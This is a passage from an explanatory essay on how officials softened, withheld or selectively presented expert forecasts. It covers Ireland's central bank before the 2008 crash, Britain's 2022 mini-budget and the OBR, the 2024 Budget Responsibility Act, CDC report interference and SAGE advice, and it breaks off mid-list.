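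All of these men had reputations to protect. The minutes and interviews make it fairly certain that managers softened the reports, but much less certain who made each change.

There were other motives besides fear of a crash. In oral evidence to the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis, published as *Tom O’Connell* (2015), O'Connell said that managers invariably watered down anything that might reflect badly on matters of concern to the government. The governor had worked closely for years with the minister who appointed him, and the finance ministry's most senior official sat on the bank's board. When O'Connell urged limits on lending, one answer was that the bank was "not going to collapse the construction sector". Honohan and colleagues likewise describe deference to the banks and a reluctance to contradict politicians of all parties or a public that had invested heavily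 in property.

### Can a warning cause the crash?

A central bank has a better excuse for discretion than most advisers, because its warnings can help bring about what they predict. Irish banks depended on foreign lenders who could refuse to renew their loans. If the central bank had announced that a fall in house prices would ruin some banks, those lenders might have withdrawn their money. The banks would then have had to lend less, pushing house prices down, and a bank that could otherwise have survived might have failed. Honohan himself had written in 2004 that Ireland was in a zone "where a crisis equilibrium could arise if confidence were to falter".

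This is a strong argument against publicly naming a weak bank, but a much weaker one against warning about house prices. If house prices are a third above a sustainable level, a warning may mostly bring forward a fall that is coming anyway, before the banks make another year of bad loans.

Whether to warn or stay silent depends on how likely a crash is in each case and how much it would cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning makes a crash 80% likely but limits its cost to 60, because lending stops sooner, while a crash after silence costs 100. The expected cost of warning is 48, so silence is better only if the chance of a crash without a warning is below 48%. Early in a boom there are fewer bad loans, so a crash set off by a warning might cost only 20. The expected cost of warning is then 16, and silence is better only if the chance of a later crash is below 16%.

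The time to warn was early in the boom, when the evidence was least conclusive. At that stage, managers at the bank thought the case for overvaluation was unproven, and in the previous decade the bank had predicted a housing crash that never came. By 2007 the evidence was much better, but managers were afraid of "frightening the horses". They therefore had a reason to stay silent at every stage of the boom. Honohan and colleagues accept that little could be done by 2007, but are unconvinced by the case for caution in the earlier years.

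The danger had a small test on the day the 2006 report came out, when RTÉ's *Central Bank warning on house prices* (2006) reported that houses were 14% overvalued, a figure close to the one the committee had kept out of the main text. No run on the banks followed. House prices did peak at around that time, but interest rates had been rising. A year later, journalists had no new estimate to report.

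O'Connell thought a hopeful public message was probably unavoidable, since a central bank could hardly announce that the banks were about to collapse. But he also said it would have been best to leave people unsure whether the landing would be hard or soft. That would have caused little alarm, and the central bank would not have had to vouch for something it had not tested.

### What the bank could have done quietly

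The authorities also did little in private, which fear of public alarm cannot explain. Between 1997 and 2002 the governor regularly wrote to the heads of the banks about their lending. In a 1998 letter he told them that if they relaxed their standards in good times, "there will be a price to pay later". The letters stopped after November 2002. Some officials said they had used stronger language in private meetings than in the reports, but bankers who were there emphatically denied it. In 2004 the central bank warned the finance minister that, on some estimates, builders were producing nearly twice as many homes as the country needed, but it told him nothing about the banks that it had not already published.

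Supervisors could also have made lenders hold more capital, as they did with one bank, whose minimum they raised from 9% to 11% over several years. The law forbade them to reveal the increase, so forceful action did not have to frighten anyone. They waited until May 2006 to act on the system as a whole, when they raised the core capital required for a mortgage covering the full price of a house from 2% to 2.4% of the loan. A later rule raised the requirement for speculative property loans from 4% to 6%. Honohan and colleagues estimated that a loan like the one in their example needed about 30%. The regulator recorded in its own minutes that the mortgage measure was not meant to reduce lending.

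A rule already limited how much a bank could lend to any one industry, but supervisors noted breaches without acting on them. They worried that tougher rules would make Irish banks lose business, although institutions they regulated held over 96% of the mortgage market. They also had at most two people supervising each major bank. O'Connell says his economists never saw how much individual developers owed. The economists who understood the housing market and the supervisors who could inspect the loans barely shared what they knew, so both underestimated the danger.

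Hurley eventually conceded that there was a basis for action by about the end of 2005 and that the Central Bank should have "escalated and reinforced its warnings", according to The Irish Times' *ECB ‘told Ireland’ to stand with failing banks*.

### The IMF in the same years

Doubters inside the Central Bank got little outside support. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) team spent two weeks in Dublin in March 2006 to look for weaknesses in the financial system. It reported that the system's outlook was positive and that the main banks had enough capital to withstand a range of shocks.

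The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office later examined the fund's work from 2004 to 2007. Its summary, *Progress Report to the IMFC* (2011), says that the fund "fell short in warning member countries" about the growing risks. The full evaluation, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), partly blamed groupthink, a shared outlook that few people inside the fund questioned. It also found that staff who were wary of criticising the governments of the largest member countries censored themselves.

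Protecting dissenters may reduce self-censorship, but groupthink is harder to correct because people never form the doubts in the first place. The Central Bank of Ireland had plenty of doubters. The IMF's visiting team had no construction industry to protect and little reason to fear Irish politicians, so its mistake looks more like groupthink, though deference to its hosts may have contributed.

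In their reply, IMF staff (2011) wanted future analysis to lead to frank discussion of vulnerabilities, "at least in private" when public discussion was impossible. This is sensible as long as someone can check that the private discussion takes place, but in Dublin nobody kept detailed records of the meetings with the banks.

### Delayed publication and outside review

One remedy is to publish the staff's unedited forecast later, when it can no longer move markets. Economists at the US Federal Reserve write a forecast before each scheduled meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. The Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets* explains that the public can read it after about five years. This was routine long before 2008 and continues in 2026. The Fed releases these forecasts even when they turned out to be wrong. In the forecast of 17 January 2020 (Federal Reserve,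 2020), the staff expected unemployment to edge down to 3.3% by the end of the year and stay there through 2022, but the pandemic pushed it to almost 15% by April.

Under a similar rule, Dublin would have released the 2005 red traffic light in 2010, too late to save a bank. But a manager might hesitate to change red to amber if he knows that both versions will be published. The deterrent is weaker for officials who expect to retire before publication.

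The other remedy is to ask an outsider to review the forecasts. After the Bank of England had badly underestimated inflation, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He made 12 recommendations in April 2024. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reports that he wanted the bank to modernise its outdated technology, stop highlighting a single central forecast and publish alternative scenarios. Publishing scenarios would address a fault in the Irish reports, which emphasised the most likely outcome and neglected the dangerous one.

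The bank accepted all 12 recommendations but has phased them in. In late 2024 its deputy governor, Lombardelli, said in *Managing the present, shaping the future* that it was giving scenarios a more central role in its policymaking and still had "a long way to go". Bernanke had also asked that staff point out and explain significant forecast errors. The bank acted on this in January 2026 with the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). *Learning from forecast errors*, by Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), sets out the methods behind the report.

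Explaining errors in public makes it harder to repeat a comfortable forecast year after year, but it does not stop a manager from softening the next one. The value of outside review also depends on the reviewer. Bernanke's review came after the mistakes were obvious, whereas the IMF team visited Dublin while there was still time to act, and its praise made it harder for doubters to argue their case. Both remedies leave the institution writing its own forecasts. Britain has instead given its budget forecasts to an independent body set up by law.

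## Britain's 2022 mini-budget and the forecast that was not commissioned

Until 2010 the British Treasury produced the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances, and the finance minister, known as the chancellor of the exchequer, made the final decisions on them. A chancellor could make a tax cut look affordable by assuming slightly faster growth, and critics suspected that several had. George Osborne, who became chancellor in May 2010, handed the forecasts to a new body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which Parliament established in law the following year. Sir Robert Chote, who ran it for most of its first decade, said in evidence published by UK Parliament that such a body is valuable primarily because it makes the public finances more transparent, including the risks around any central forecast.

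A chancellor cannot tell the OBR what to predict, because its three-member committee has complete discretion over how it does its work. The government adopts the OBR's forecasts as official, and a chancellor who rejects one must tell Parliament why. Until 2024, however, the chancellor decided when the OBR published forecasts. The law required at least two a year, but a chancellor could announce a tax cut of any size between them without commissioning another.

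### The draft and the offer

In the summer of 2022 the Conservative Party was choosing a new prime minister, and both candidates had proposed an emergency budget for September. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) began work on a forecast on 29 July. Tax Journal's *Treasury Committee calls for OBR forecasts* reports that the OBR told MPs it could have a forecast ready by 21 September, though with less complete analysis than usual.

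Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September and appointed Kwasi Kwarteng as chancellor. That day the OBR sent him a 21-page note, dated 5 September, which he had not requested. The OBR offered to publish an updated version alongside any statement that month, including the effects of new policies, if Kwarteng asked for one and his officials described the policies in time. Hughes (2023), the OBR's chair at the time, later released the note.

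The note showed that the public finances had worsened considerably since the last published forecast, and that they looked even worse based on the latest gas prices and interest rates.

| | March forecast | September draft | Draft with late-August prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2023 | Up nearly 2% | Down 2% | Down 3% |
| Extra borrowing per year, compared with March | – | £21.8bn | About £31bn |
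| Room to spare on the debt target | £27.8bn | £25.6bn | £8.8bn |
| Current budget (revenue minus day-to-day spending) | £31.6bn surplus | £2.7bn deficit | £7.2bn deficit |

The last two rows are for 2024-25 in the March forecast and 2025-26 in the others, because the targets applied three years ahead. They exclude a May package of help with living costs, which made little difference to either. The OBR also expected a year-long recession, inflation peaking at 13.5% and record debt interest spending of £122.1 billion.

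So the government was already on course to miss one of its own targets before it cut any taxes.

Kwarteng did not take up the offer. Within 48 hours of his appointment he had also sacked Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior official. On 20 September Mel Stride, the Conservative chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked Kwarteng to publish a forecast with his statement that Friday. According to Civil Service World, the government replied that it would keep to the usual two forecasts a year. The day before the statement, Stride told Dunn of the *New Statesman* that the Treasury was withholding an OBR report.

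On 23 September Kwarteng announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year. He abolished the 45% top rate of income tax, cut the basic rate from 20% to 19%, and cancelled a planned rise in corporation tax and a recent payroll levy for health and social care. In Hansard's *The Growth Plan Debate* (2022), Stride welcomed much of this but said the lack of a forecast left "a vast void at the centre" of it.

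The Treasury published its own estimates of what each tax cut would cost, but not an up-to-date baseline, without which the costs are hard to interpret. Kwarteng's draft showed a current deficit of £7.2 billion in 2025-26 on the latest prices, with the levy raising £17.3 billion that year and the corporation tax rise £19.6 billion. Without those two taxes, the deficit would be about £44 billion, before counting the income tax cuts or any extra growth. A reader with only the March forecast, which showed a £31.6 billion surplus, would have calculated a deficit of a few billion pounds.

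The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the price of gilts (British government bonds) fell so sharply that the Bank of England began buying them on 28 September. The next day Hughes disclosed the draft and the rejected offer in a letter to two Scottish National Party MPs, who had asked for an urgent forecast. Truss sacked Kwarteng on 14 October and announced her resignation six days later. The OBR published its forecast on 17 November.

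Kwarteng did not commission a forecast, but the OBR had written a first draft anyway, so he also had to keep that draft unpublished. The OBR had said publicly that it was ready to produce a forecast, so investors knew he could have had one and could draw their own conclusions from its absence. Not commissioning a forecast still had an advantage for him over commissioning one and disagreeing with it, because he never had to tell Parliament why he thought the official forecasters were wrong.

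### Was there time?

Truss said on 2 October that the government "simply didn't have time" for a forecast. The OBR normally gets at least ten weeks' notice. During that time the Treasury sends it planned policies, the OBR estimates their effects, and ministers adjust the policies, usually several times. Kwarteng had been in office for 17 days when he presented the mini-budget. Help with energy bills, which could have cost more than £100 billion, was urgent because bills were due to rise in October. The OBR acknowledged that earlier governments had also made large announcements in a crisis without a forecast.

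But the OBR had already been working for eight weeks by 23 September, and it had produced quicker, less detailed forecasts six times in 12 years. The Ferret's *Claim there wasn’t time for forecast alongside Growth Plan is Mostly False* (2022) quotes Hughes's letter of 29 September, in which he wrote that an update would have met the legal standard. The tax cuts were much less urgent than the energy support. The corporation tax rise, for example, was not due until the following April. Kwarteng could have announced the help with bills in September and left the permanent tax cuts for a budget in November.

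He gave a different reason in HM Treasury's *Growth Plan and OBR Forecast* (2022), a letter to Stride dated 10 October, arguing that it would be wrong to publish the draft because it did not include his policies. That is a fair objection to publishing the draft, but the OBR had offered him a version that would have included them. In the same letter he brought the next forecast forward to 31 October and said this would allow a full process. That date was less than six weeks after the mini-budget, so the ten-week rule could evidently be relaxed when he wanted a forecast.

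The strongest part of the defence is that a rushed forecast of a large and unusual package might have been very inaccurate. Hughes had warned in August that a faster forecast would be somewhat less broad and deep, and his staff had calculated much of the draft themselves instead of running the hundreds of models that government departments normally use. But the OBR could have warned readers about these limits in the forecast, as it had in the draft.

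### How much of the market fall was due to the missing forecast?

The Herald reported that the lack of a forecast troubled investors, but they had other reasons to sell gilts. Interest rates were rising around the world, and the yield on ten-year gilts had already risen from about 1% in March to 3% by the end of August. The government was about to borrow heavily for tax cuts and energy support while inflation was close to 10%. The Bank of England had announced on 22 September that it would start selling some of the gilts it owned, and Kwarteng said that weekend that more tax cuts were to come.

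Pension funds then made the fall much worse. Many had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to gilts, so that their assets would move in line with the pensions they owed. Suppose, to simplify, that a fund holds £300 million of gilts, bought with £100 million of its own money and £200 million of borrowed money. A rise of one percentage point in the yield on a long-dated gilt can cut its price by about 20%. The fund's gilts would then be worth £240 million, but it would still owe £200 million, so its own stake would shrink to £40 million and its holdings would go from three times its stake to six times. To get back to three times, it would have to sell £120 million of gilts, half of what it has left. When many funds do this at once, the price falls again and they have to sell more. The Bank bought gilts to stop this spiral, which any sudden rise in yields could have started.

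Gilt yields fell sharply on 17 October, when Kwarteng's successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the tax cuts. The OBR didn't publish its forecast until a month later, which suggests that the policies had worried investors more than the lack of a forecast. But yields may also have fallen because the Bank had given pension funds time to reduce their borrowing and because Hunt had promised a forecast.

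A forecast published on 23 September might not have calmed anyone, since it would probably have shown the government missing its targets by a wide margin. It might have done more good a week earlier, because a chancellor who knows that the OBR is about to publish a deficit of that size has a strong reason to shrink the package before announcing it.

### Getting the note released

On the day of the mini-budget, someone made a Freedom of Information request for any preparatory work the OBR had done. The OBR refused, for reasons set out in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2023). Forecasters and the Treasury exchange confidential drafts while they prepare a budget, and the OBR said it would feel unable to send such market-sensitive material if it might become public. It also thought that publishing a series of incomplete forecasts would confuse readers and damage confidence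 in the final one.

The independent forecaster had a reason to help keep its own warning secret. It needs the Treasury to tell it about planned policies, and officials may be less open with a body that publishes what they discuss.

The commissioner, who enforces the law, accepted that the process needed some protection but ordered the OBR to release the note in July 2023. He pointed out that the OBR had sent one note and the chancellor had not commissioned anything in response, so there had been no exchange. He also doubted that officials with a legal duty to be objective and transparent would become less frank. Above all, he thought the events of that autumn had created an "exceptionally weighty public interest" in disclosure.

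Hughes published the note on 24 July 2023, ten months after the request, and called the case "finely balanced". He cautioned that the note had assumed gas prices that proved too high and interest rates that proved too low. It was therefore not a very accurate guide to 2023. But the chancellor had received it before he cut taxes, and the public learned its contents only after he and the prime minister had left office. The commissioner relied so heavily on the exceptional circumstances that the ruling may not help much in a more ordinary case.

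### The 2024 Act

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and quickly passed a law to prevent a repeat. The *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* requires the Treasury to ask the OBR for a forecast that takes account of any "fiscally significant" measures before a minister announces them to the House of Commons. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee that it considers the measures significant and publish its own report as soon as is reasonably practicable. The report must estimate what the measures cost, but it need not be a full forecast.

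The government's *Draft Charter for Budget Responsibility text on the fiscal lock* (2024) sets the threshold at 1% of GDP in any year of the forecast. On the GDP figures in the September 2022 note, that would have been between £25 billion and £30 billion, well below Kwarteng's £45 billion. The OBR has to add up costs and savings separately, so a chancellor cannot avoid scrutiny of a £30 billion tax cut by pairing it with £30 billion of spending cuts. The Act also prevents a chancellor from avoiding scrutiny by splitting a package into several announcements.

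The rule exempts measures that respond to an emergency and are intended to end within two years. This exemption would plausibly have covered the energy support of 2022, but not the permanent tax cuts. The Treasury has to explain why it thinks there is an emergency, and the OBR can publish a report anyway if it reasonably disagrees. Without that power, a chancellor could avoid the rule by declaring an emergency.

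According to Ross Martin's *The Budget Responsibility Bill*, the Act took effect on 15 October 2024. The Act has some gaps. A chancellor who broke the rule could still announce a package before the OBR had assessed it, and in 2022 the pound hit its record low within one working day of the statement. The OBR also consults the chancellor about the date of its report, although it makes the decision itself. The Act probably works mainly as a deterrent, since a chancellor gains little by not requesting an analysis that the OBR will publish anyway.

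The Act also does nothing about how a chancellor describes a forecast that does exist, which was the subject of the next dispute.

### The autumn of 2025

On 4 November 2025, three weeks before her budget, the Labour chancellor Rachel Reeves gave an unusual speech in Downing Street. She said that Britain's productivity was weaker than previously thought and that this meant lower tax receipts. Many listeners expected her to raise income tax rates, which would have broken an election promise.

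The OBR had lowered its productivity forecast, which by itself would have cut annual revenue by about £16 billion. But it also expected higher inflation and wages to increase revenue by more than that. On 31 October, four days before the speech, it had told the Treasury that Reeves was on course to meet her main borrowing rule with £4.2 billion to spare, but she did not mention this.

The public might normally have learned the figure only from the forecast published on budget day, 26 November. Two days later the OBR also released a letter to the Treasury Committee giving the dates and results of each round of forecasts it had sent the Treasury. David Miles, a member of the OBR's own committee, explained in the Treasury Committee's *Budget 2025* (2025) that the 31 October figure would have been public anyway and that only the two earlier rounds were new. Over the autumn, the margin had moved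 from slightly negative to slightly positive.

The Conservatives accused Reeves of inventing a crisis to justify tax rises that would pay for welfare. Stride, by then the shadow chancellor, complained that she had mentioned the loss of revenue but not the gains that outweighed it (Hansard, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate*, 2025). In the House of Lords, an opposition speaker said the letter showed that Reeves had known since 17 September that higher revenue offset most of the downgrade (Hansard, *OBR Forecasts Debate*, 2025).

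Ministers replied that the £16 billion loss was real, and that Reeves had said in the same speech that she wanted a larger safety margin. Miles largely agreed with her, and the BBC's *Reeves did not mislead on challenges facing UK ahead of Budget* reports his view that her description of the finances as very challenging was not misleading. The £4.2 billion surplus did not yet include the cost of the government's decisions to abandon cuts to sickness benefits and to pensioners' winter fuel payments. These came to about £7 billion, turning the surplus into a deficit of roughly £3 billion. To reach her final margin of £21.7 billion, Reeves therefore needed almost £25 billion, before she paid for anything new.

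Her conclusion was therefore sound, but her explanation was selective. Most of the money was needed because the government had chosen to reverse its welfare cuts and to seek a bigger margin, but a listener on 4 November would have thought that the OBR's productivity forecast had caused the shortfall. Like the public papers on Iraq, her explanation left out the reassuring part of the advice, because bad news helped her case for higher taxes.

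The press briefings ten days later are harder to defend. On 13 and 14 November newspapers reported that Reeves had dropped the idea of raising income tax rates because the forecast had improved, and gilt prices moved sharply. Miles told MPs that he did not know where the story came from and that there had been no such good news. The final forecast before policy decisions was already two weeks old. Stride said the briefings could only have come from inside the government. That is likely, but nobody has publicly identified who gave them.

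The OBR had raised the leaks with Treasury officials in private, but it said almost nothing in public until the budget was over. The exception was a technical update on 14 November to its *November 2025 forecast timetable* (2025), which gave the dates of the market prices it had used. Miles said the OBR published the letter mainly to correct misconceptions about its work. Some reports had suggested that its forecasts were swinging wildly, or that government pressure had led it to choose a convenient period for measuring interest rates. The OBR had settled in July how it would choose that period.

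The Treasury agreed to the letter on condition that it set no precedent. A minister told Parliament that Reeves had been content for the OBR to publish it (Hansard, 2025). Bobby Dean, a member of the committee, asked why the OBR could not publish every round alongside the final forecast, and Miles conceded that this might be sensible. Three years earlier, the OBR had argued that it could not work with the Treasury if its drafts might become public. A table of headline figures reveals much less than a 21-page note, but releasing the table did no obvious harm.

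Hughes resigned on 1 December. The known reason is that outsiders had been able to open the OBR's budget document online before Reeves delivered her speech, and he took responsibility for what the OBR called the worst failure in its history. His resignation also led to suspicion that he had lost his job over the letter. It left a vacancy on the OBR's committee, whose members are recruited by the Treasury but must be approved by the Treasury Committee.

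In July 2026 Britain again had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and a new chancellor, John Healey, between elections. The foreword to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) records that the OBR gave the incoming chancellor an assessment of the economy and public finances on 20 July, much as it had for Kwarteng. This time the government announced the budget date on 31 July, more than ten weeks ahead, and the OBR published a full forecast in October.

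## Covid-19 reports and models in the United States and Britain

During the Covid-19 pandemic, infections could double in a week or two, so a warning could lose much of its value in days and a projection could be badly out of date within a month. In the United States, political appointees tried to soften or delay scientific reports that reflected poorly on the government. In Britain, Prime Minister Boris Johnson rejected his scientists' advice in September 2020 to consider a short lockdown. The public learned of that advice three weeks later. At the end of October, Johnson announced a longer lockdown at a press conference where his chief scientific adviser showed an outdated worst-case scenario.

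### The voice of the CDC

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, which doctors and local health officials read for news of outbreaks. The CDC is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose head is a political appointee. By long custom, nobody outside the CDC took part in editing the weekly report.

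Its editor, Charlotte Kent, described the process to congressional staff in *Interview of Charlotte Kent* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2020). Each article passes up through the authors' team, branch, division and centre, then goes to any other part of the agency whose subject it touches. Senior scientists read the proof and grade their comments from one to three, and the authors must deal with every level-one comment before the article can proceed. It then appears without the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, so staff call it "the voice of CDC". The Central Bank of Ireland's economists, by contrast, published their house-price estimates with such a disclaimer. An article without one can do more to help or embarrass a politician.

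Before the pandemic, the CDC shared only the titles of forthcoming articles outside the agency. No law required this, and a phone call and a few emails were enough to change the custom. In May 2020 Anne Schuchat, the CDC's second-in-command, published an article about the first months of the outbreak. Two CDC officials later told the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the article upset the health secretary, Alex Azar. They said he warned that his department, HHS, would take control of the reports if the CDC did not "get in line".

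The CDC's deputy chief of staff had Kent add several outsiders to the list of people who received summaries in advance. One was Paul Alexander, an adviser to Michael Caputo, the Trump ally who ran the HHS press office. Kent didn't object, because she thought an emergency on this scale required the whole government to coordinate. That justified telling other officials what was coming, but not letting a press office comment on the science.

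### Nineteen reports

The subcommittee, which had a Democratic majority, collected more than 200,000 pages of documents, interviewed 19 senior officials and published a report on interference with the CDC in October 2022. It counted at least 19 scientific reports that appointees had tried to alter, rebut or delay: 18 articles in the weekly report and one urgent alert to doctors. It found that the appointees had changed or delayed at least five of the 19. Kent put the number of articles published during the pandemic at 163 by December 2020, so the appointees targeted roughly one in nine.

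| Report | What appointees did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on a dangerous inflammatory illness in children, May | Held it and disputed the link to Covid-19 | Published a day late |
| Early spread of the virus in the US, June | Asked for a milder title and praise for the administration | "Limited" added to the title, no praise |
| Outbreak at a Georgia summer camp, July | Criticised the summary and asked for a delay | Mention of schools removed, published two days late |
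| Prescriptions of hydroxychloroquine, planned for June | Discussed "shelving" an article on the drug and drafted a rebuttal | Published in September, rebuttal never published |
| Outbreak that began with a 13-year-old, October | Suggested a different title | Title changed |

Most of the changes were small, and some were defensible. The article on early spread described transmission in January and February as limited, so the new title was not false. But Alexander's reasons had little to do with accuracy. He worried that journalists would ask why the president had closed the border to travellers from China in January but waited until March to do the same for Europe. Caputo passed this on to Robert Redfield, the director of the CDC, who replied "I agree with Paul". Separating an agency from its parent department gives little protection when the agency's own head supports the department's interference.

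The outbreak at the Georgia camp mattered because President Trump was urging schools to reopen. Of 344 campers and staff with test results, 260 tested positive. The CDC had planned to publish its study of the outbreak on 29 July, but Redfield asked for a delay. On 31 July he told the subcommittee that children should return to classrooms in September. He did not mention the study, which the CDC released about 15 minutes after the hearing ended.

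The two-day delay didn't affect the science, but it meant that members of Congress couldn't question Redfield about the study when he testified. He later said he didn't remember the reason for the delay and doubted that it had to do with his testimony. Kent had understood that the delay was meant to keep other news from drawing attention away from the study.

The subcommittee also documented a three-month gap in the CDC's press briefings. On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC scientist, told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and that disruption to everyday life "may be severe". Share prices fell and Trump was angry. The CDC had held 17 telephone briefings for journalists in January and February, but they soon stopped and did not resume until mid-June, because the vice president's office now controlled approval and kept refusing or ignoring requests. Schuchat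 believed that fewer people would have died early in the pandemic if the CDC had been free to speak. Nobody can reliably estimate the effect, but the gap probably did more harm than all the edits to the weekly report, which few members of the public read.

### The demand to stop publication

Bill Hall, a career official and senior HHS spokesman, objected as early as June, telling Alexander that the press office did not clear scientific articles, "as that arena needs to remain an independent process". Alexander then began writing to CDC staff directly, according to the letter in which the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2020) announced its subpoenas.

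On 8 August he sent Redfield, Kent and others an email accusing the CDC of writing "hit pieces on the administration". He wanted the agency to change or withdraw two published articles about children and to stop all further reports, writing, "Nothing to go out unless I read and agree with the findings". Redfield did not comply, and the CDC kept publishing the reports.

Accounts of what happened to the email differ. Christine Casey, standing in for Kent, said that her superior, Michael Iademarco, told her to delete it and said the order came from Redfield. She printed a copy before passing the instruction to Kent, who went to delete the email and found it was already gone. Iademarco told investigators he did not recall giving the instruction. Redfield denied ordering the deletion and said he had told staff to ignore Alexander. HHS said that Kent's email "was never deleted – it was archived"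 (Alonso-Zaldivar, 2020, *House panel alleges Trump officials attacked CDC reports about coronavirus spread*).

The evidence that somebody told staff to delete the email is fairly strong, because Casey described the conversation first-hand and kept a printout. The evidence against Redfield is weaker, because neither Casey nor Kent heard the order from him. Kent also understood that Redfield's own copy would survive as a public record, so deleting the staff's copies would have been a poor way to hide the email.

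Objections inside the government did not stop Alexander. On 9 September a Politico reporter asked HHS about him. Two days later the CDC removed him from the distribution list for summaries, and within a week he had left the department.

### What the editor said

Kent gave her interview on 7 December 2020. Three days later the two parties published accounts of it that were hard to reconcile.

The Republican Steve Scalise said in the House Oversight Committee's *Select Subcommittee Witness Confirms No Politicization of CDC Scientific Publications* (2020) that Kent had "unequivocally confirmed that there was no political interference". Kent had not confirmed this. When a Republican lawyer asked whether she ever let anything affect the scientific integrity of the reports, she described her own conduct, replying that she was very committed to maintaining it. Later in the interview she said that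 agreeing to Alexander's request to "collaborate" could have created a perception of influence over the science.

Scalise's statement also claimed that nobody outside the CDC had ever delayed a report. It quoted Kent's "No" to a question about this, but left out her next sentences, which described the two-day delay to the Georgia study. Her answer is defensible because she attributed the request for that delay to Redfield, who was inside the CDC. But she wrote in a July email that the request came from "Dr. Redfield and HHS".

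Another quotation is harder to excuse. The statement quotes Kent as saying that she discussed the timing of reports "all the time", followed by an ellipsis and a remark about communicating effectively. According to the transcript, she said in the omitted sentence that this was the only request she could recall that concerned Redfield and communication around him.

The Republicans had a stronger case about the reports' content. Kent said that Redfield's edits to the Georgia study had not changed its science, and that Alexander's comments sometimes pointed to passages an outsider might misread. Other CDC officials also told the subcommittee that the reports had kept their integrity. Schuchat added that this took "great effort", according to WISH-TV's *Probe's evidence shows Trump team's interference with CDC during pandemic*.

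The Democrats were also selective. James Clyburn, who chaired the subcommittee, wrote to Azar and Redfield about the interview in a letter that the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2020) released the same day. He did not mention Kent's confidence in the science, or her evidence that Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, had wanted the Georgia study out quickly.

The subcommittee's October 2022 report, in a section on interference, also lists the hydroxychloroquine article as planned for 30 June and published on 4 September. It leaves out Kent's explanation, which the subcommittee had, that the delays were internal, first to add newer data and then, in late August, to change how the tables expressed the increase. Without that explanation, readers would naturally assume that the appointees had held the article up. The titles support Kent's account, since the draft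 covered January to April and the published version January to June. But she admitted that she didn't know every detail, and she had never seen the emails about "shelving".

The record shows a persistent campaign that produced a few small changes and delays. No witness identified a false finding that the CDC published because of it.

### How models reached British ministers

In Britain, scientific advice reached ministers mainly through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, describes SAGE as a temporary panel that the government assembles for a particular crisis. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed, mostly unpaid. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, England's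 chief medical officer.

A sub-group of modellers, SPI-M-O, compared results from several universities and agreed on a joint view. SAGE considered this alongside evidence from other fields and recorded its consensus in minutes. Vallance and Whitty then briefed the prime minister. At first SAGE also reported to COBR, the government's emergency committee, but in mid-March 2020 ministers set up new committees, and Vallance found it unclear how advice was reaching them. A simpler structure in May led ministers to ask better questions.

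A consensus is easier for ministers to use than a bundle of papers, but it can hide disagreement. SAGE's minutes often gave a level of confidence but, unlike American intelligence estimates, did not normally name dissenters. Government departments could send observers, who listened but did not join the debate. Rishi Sunak, who was chancellor during the pandemic, told *The Spectator* in 2022 that a Treasury official on the SAGE calls had reported disagreements that were missing from the minutes, a claim the minutes themselves cannot confirm or refute.

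Advice could also change on its way to ministers without anyone intending to distort it. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, complained that her government could not question SAGE's scientists directly. A Scottish public health director told the inquiry that people interpreted what they had heard, then reinterpreted it for the question at hand. In Wales, the public health agency normally spoke to ministers only through the chief medical officer. Mark Drakeford, the first minister, could not rule out that hearing from the agency directly would have changed what his government did early in 2020.

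In Northern Ireland the chief medical officer was also a senior manager in the health department, responsible for running some of its policies. Hallett recommended making the post purely advisory, so that other ministers would know they were hearing medical advice and not the department's position.

### Scenarios and forecasts

The modellers produced both forecasts and scenarios. A forecast describes what the forecaster expects to happen, while a scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions, such as no further government action and no change in people's behaviour. Their short-term projections carried recent trends forward by a few weeks. Scenarios could run for months, and officials used the severe ones to plan hospital beds and mortuaries.

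Small differences in assumptions soon become large ones. Suppose 250 people are dying each day and deaths double every 14 days. After six weeks there will be

250 × 2^(42/14) = 2,000 deaths a day.

If deaths double every 21 days instead, there will be 1,000. A model that wrongly starts from 1,000 deaths a day will give figures four times as high, 8,000 and 4,000. (Real models bend the curve as people become immune or more careful, so they don't grow like this forever.)

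Lower deaths after a lockdown do not refute a projection that assumed the government would not act. The projection's early figures are easier to check. If the projected toll for yesterday was 1,000 deaths and 250 people died, something in the model is wrong or out of date, whatever the government does next.

On 21 September 2020, Vallance told the public that if infections doubled every week, there would be about 50,000 a day by mid-October and more than 200 deaths a day a month later. He stressed that this was a scenario, not a prediction. Laboratories reported about 17,000 cases on 13 October, and critics accused him of scaremongering. But testing missed many infections, and by mid-November about 400 people a day were dying, roughly twice his figure.

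### The advice of 21 September

Johnson had spent part of the previous day hearing scientists argue about lockdowns. The speakers included Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan, who opposed lockdowns, and John Edmunds, a SAGE modeller who wanted tighter restrictions. Inviting dissenters was reasonable, since SAGE gave ministers only an agreed view. Angela McLean, another government science adviser, told the inquiry that she did not remember Johnson "saying anything" in response to the advice for a short lockdown, according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*.

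SAGE met on the 21st. Its minutes listed five measures for ministers to consider introducing immediately:

- a "circuit breaker", meaning a short lockdown to bring infections back down
- working from home for everyone who could
- a ban on most visits between households
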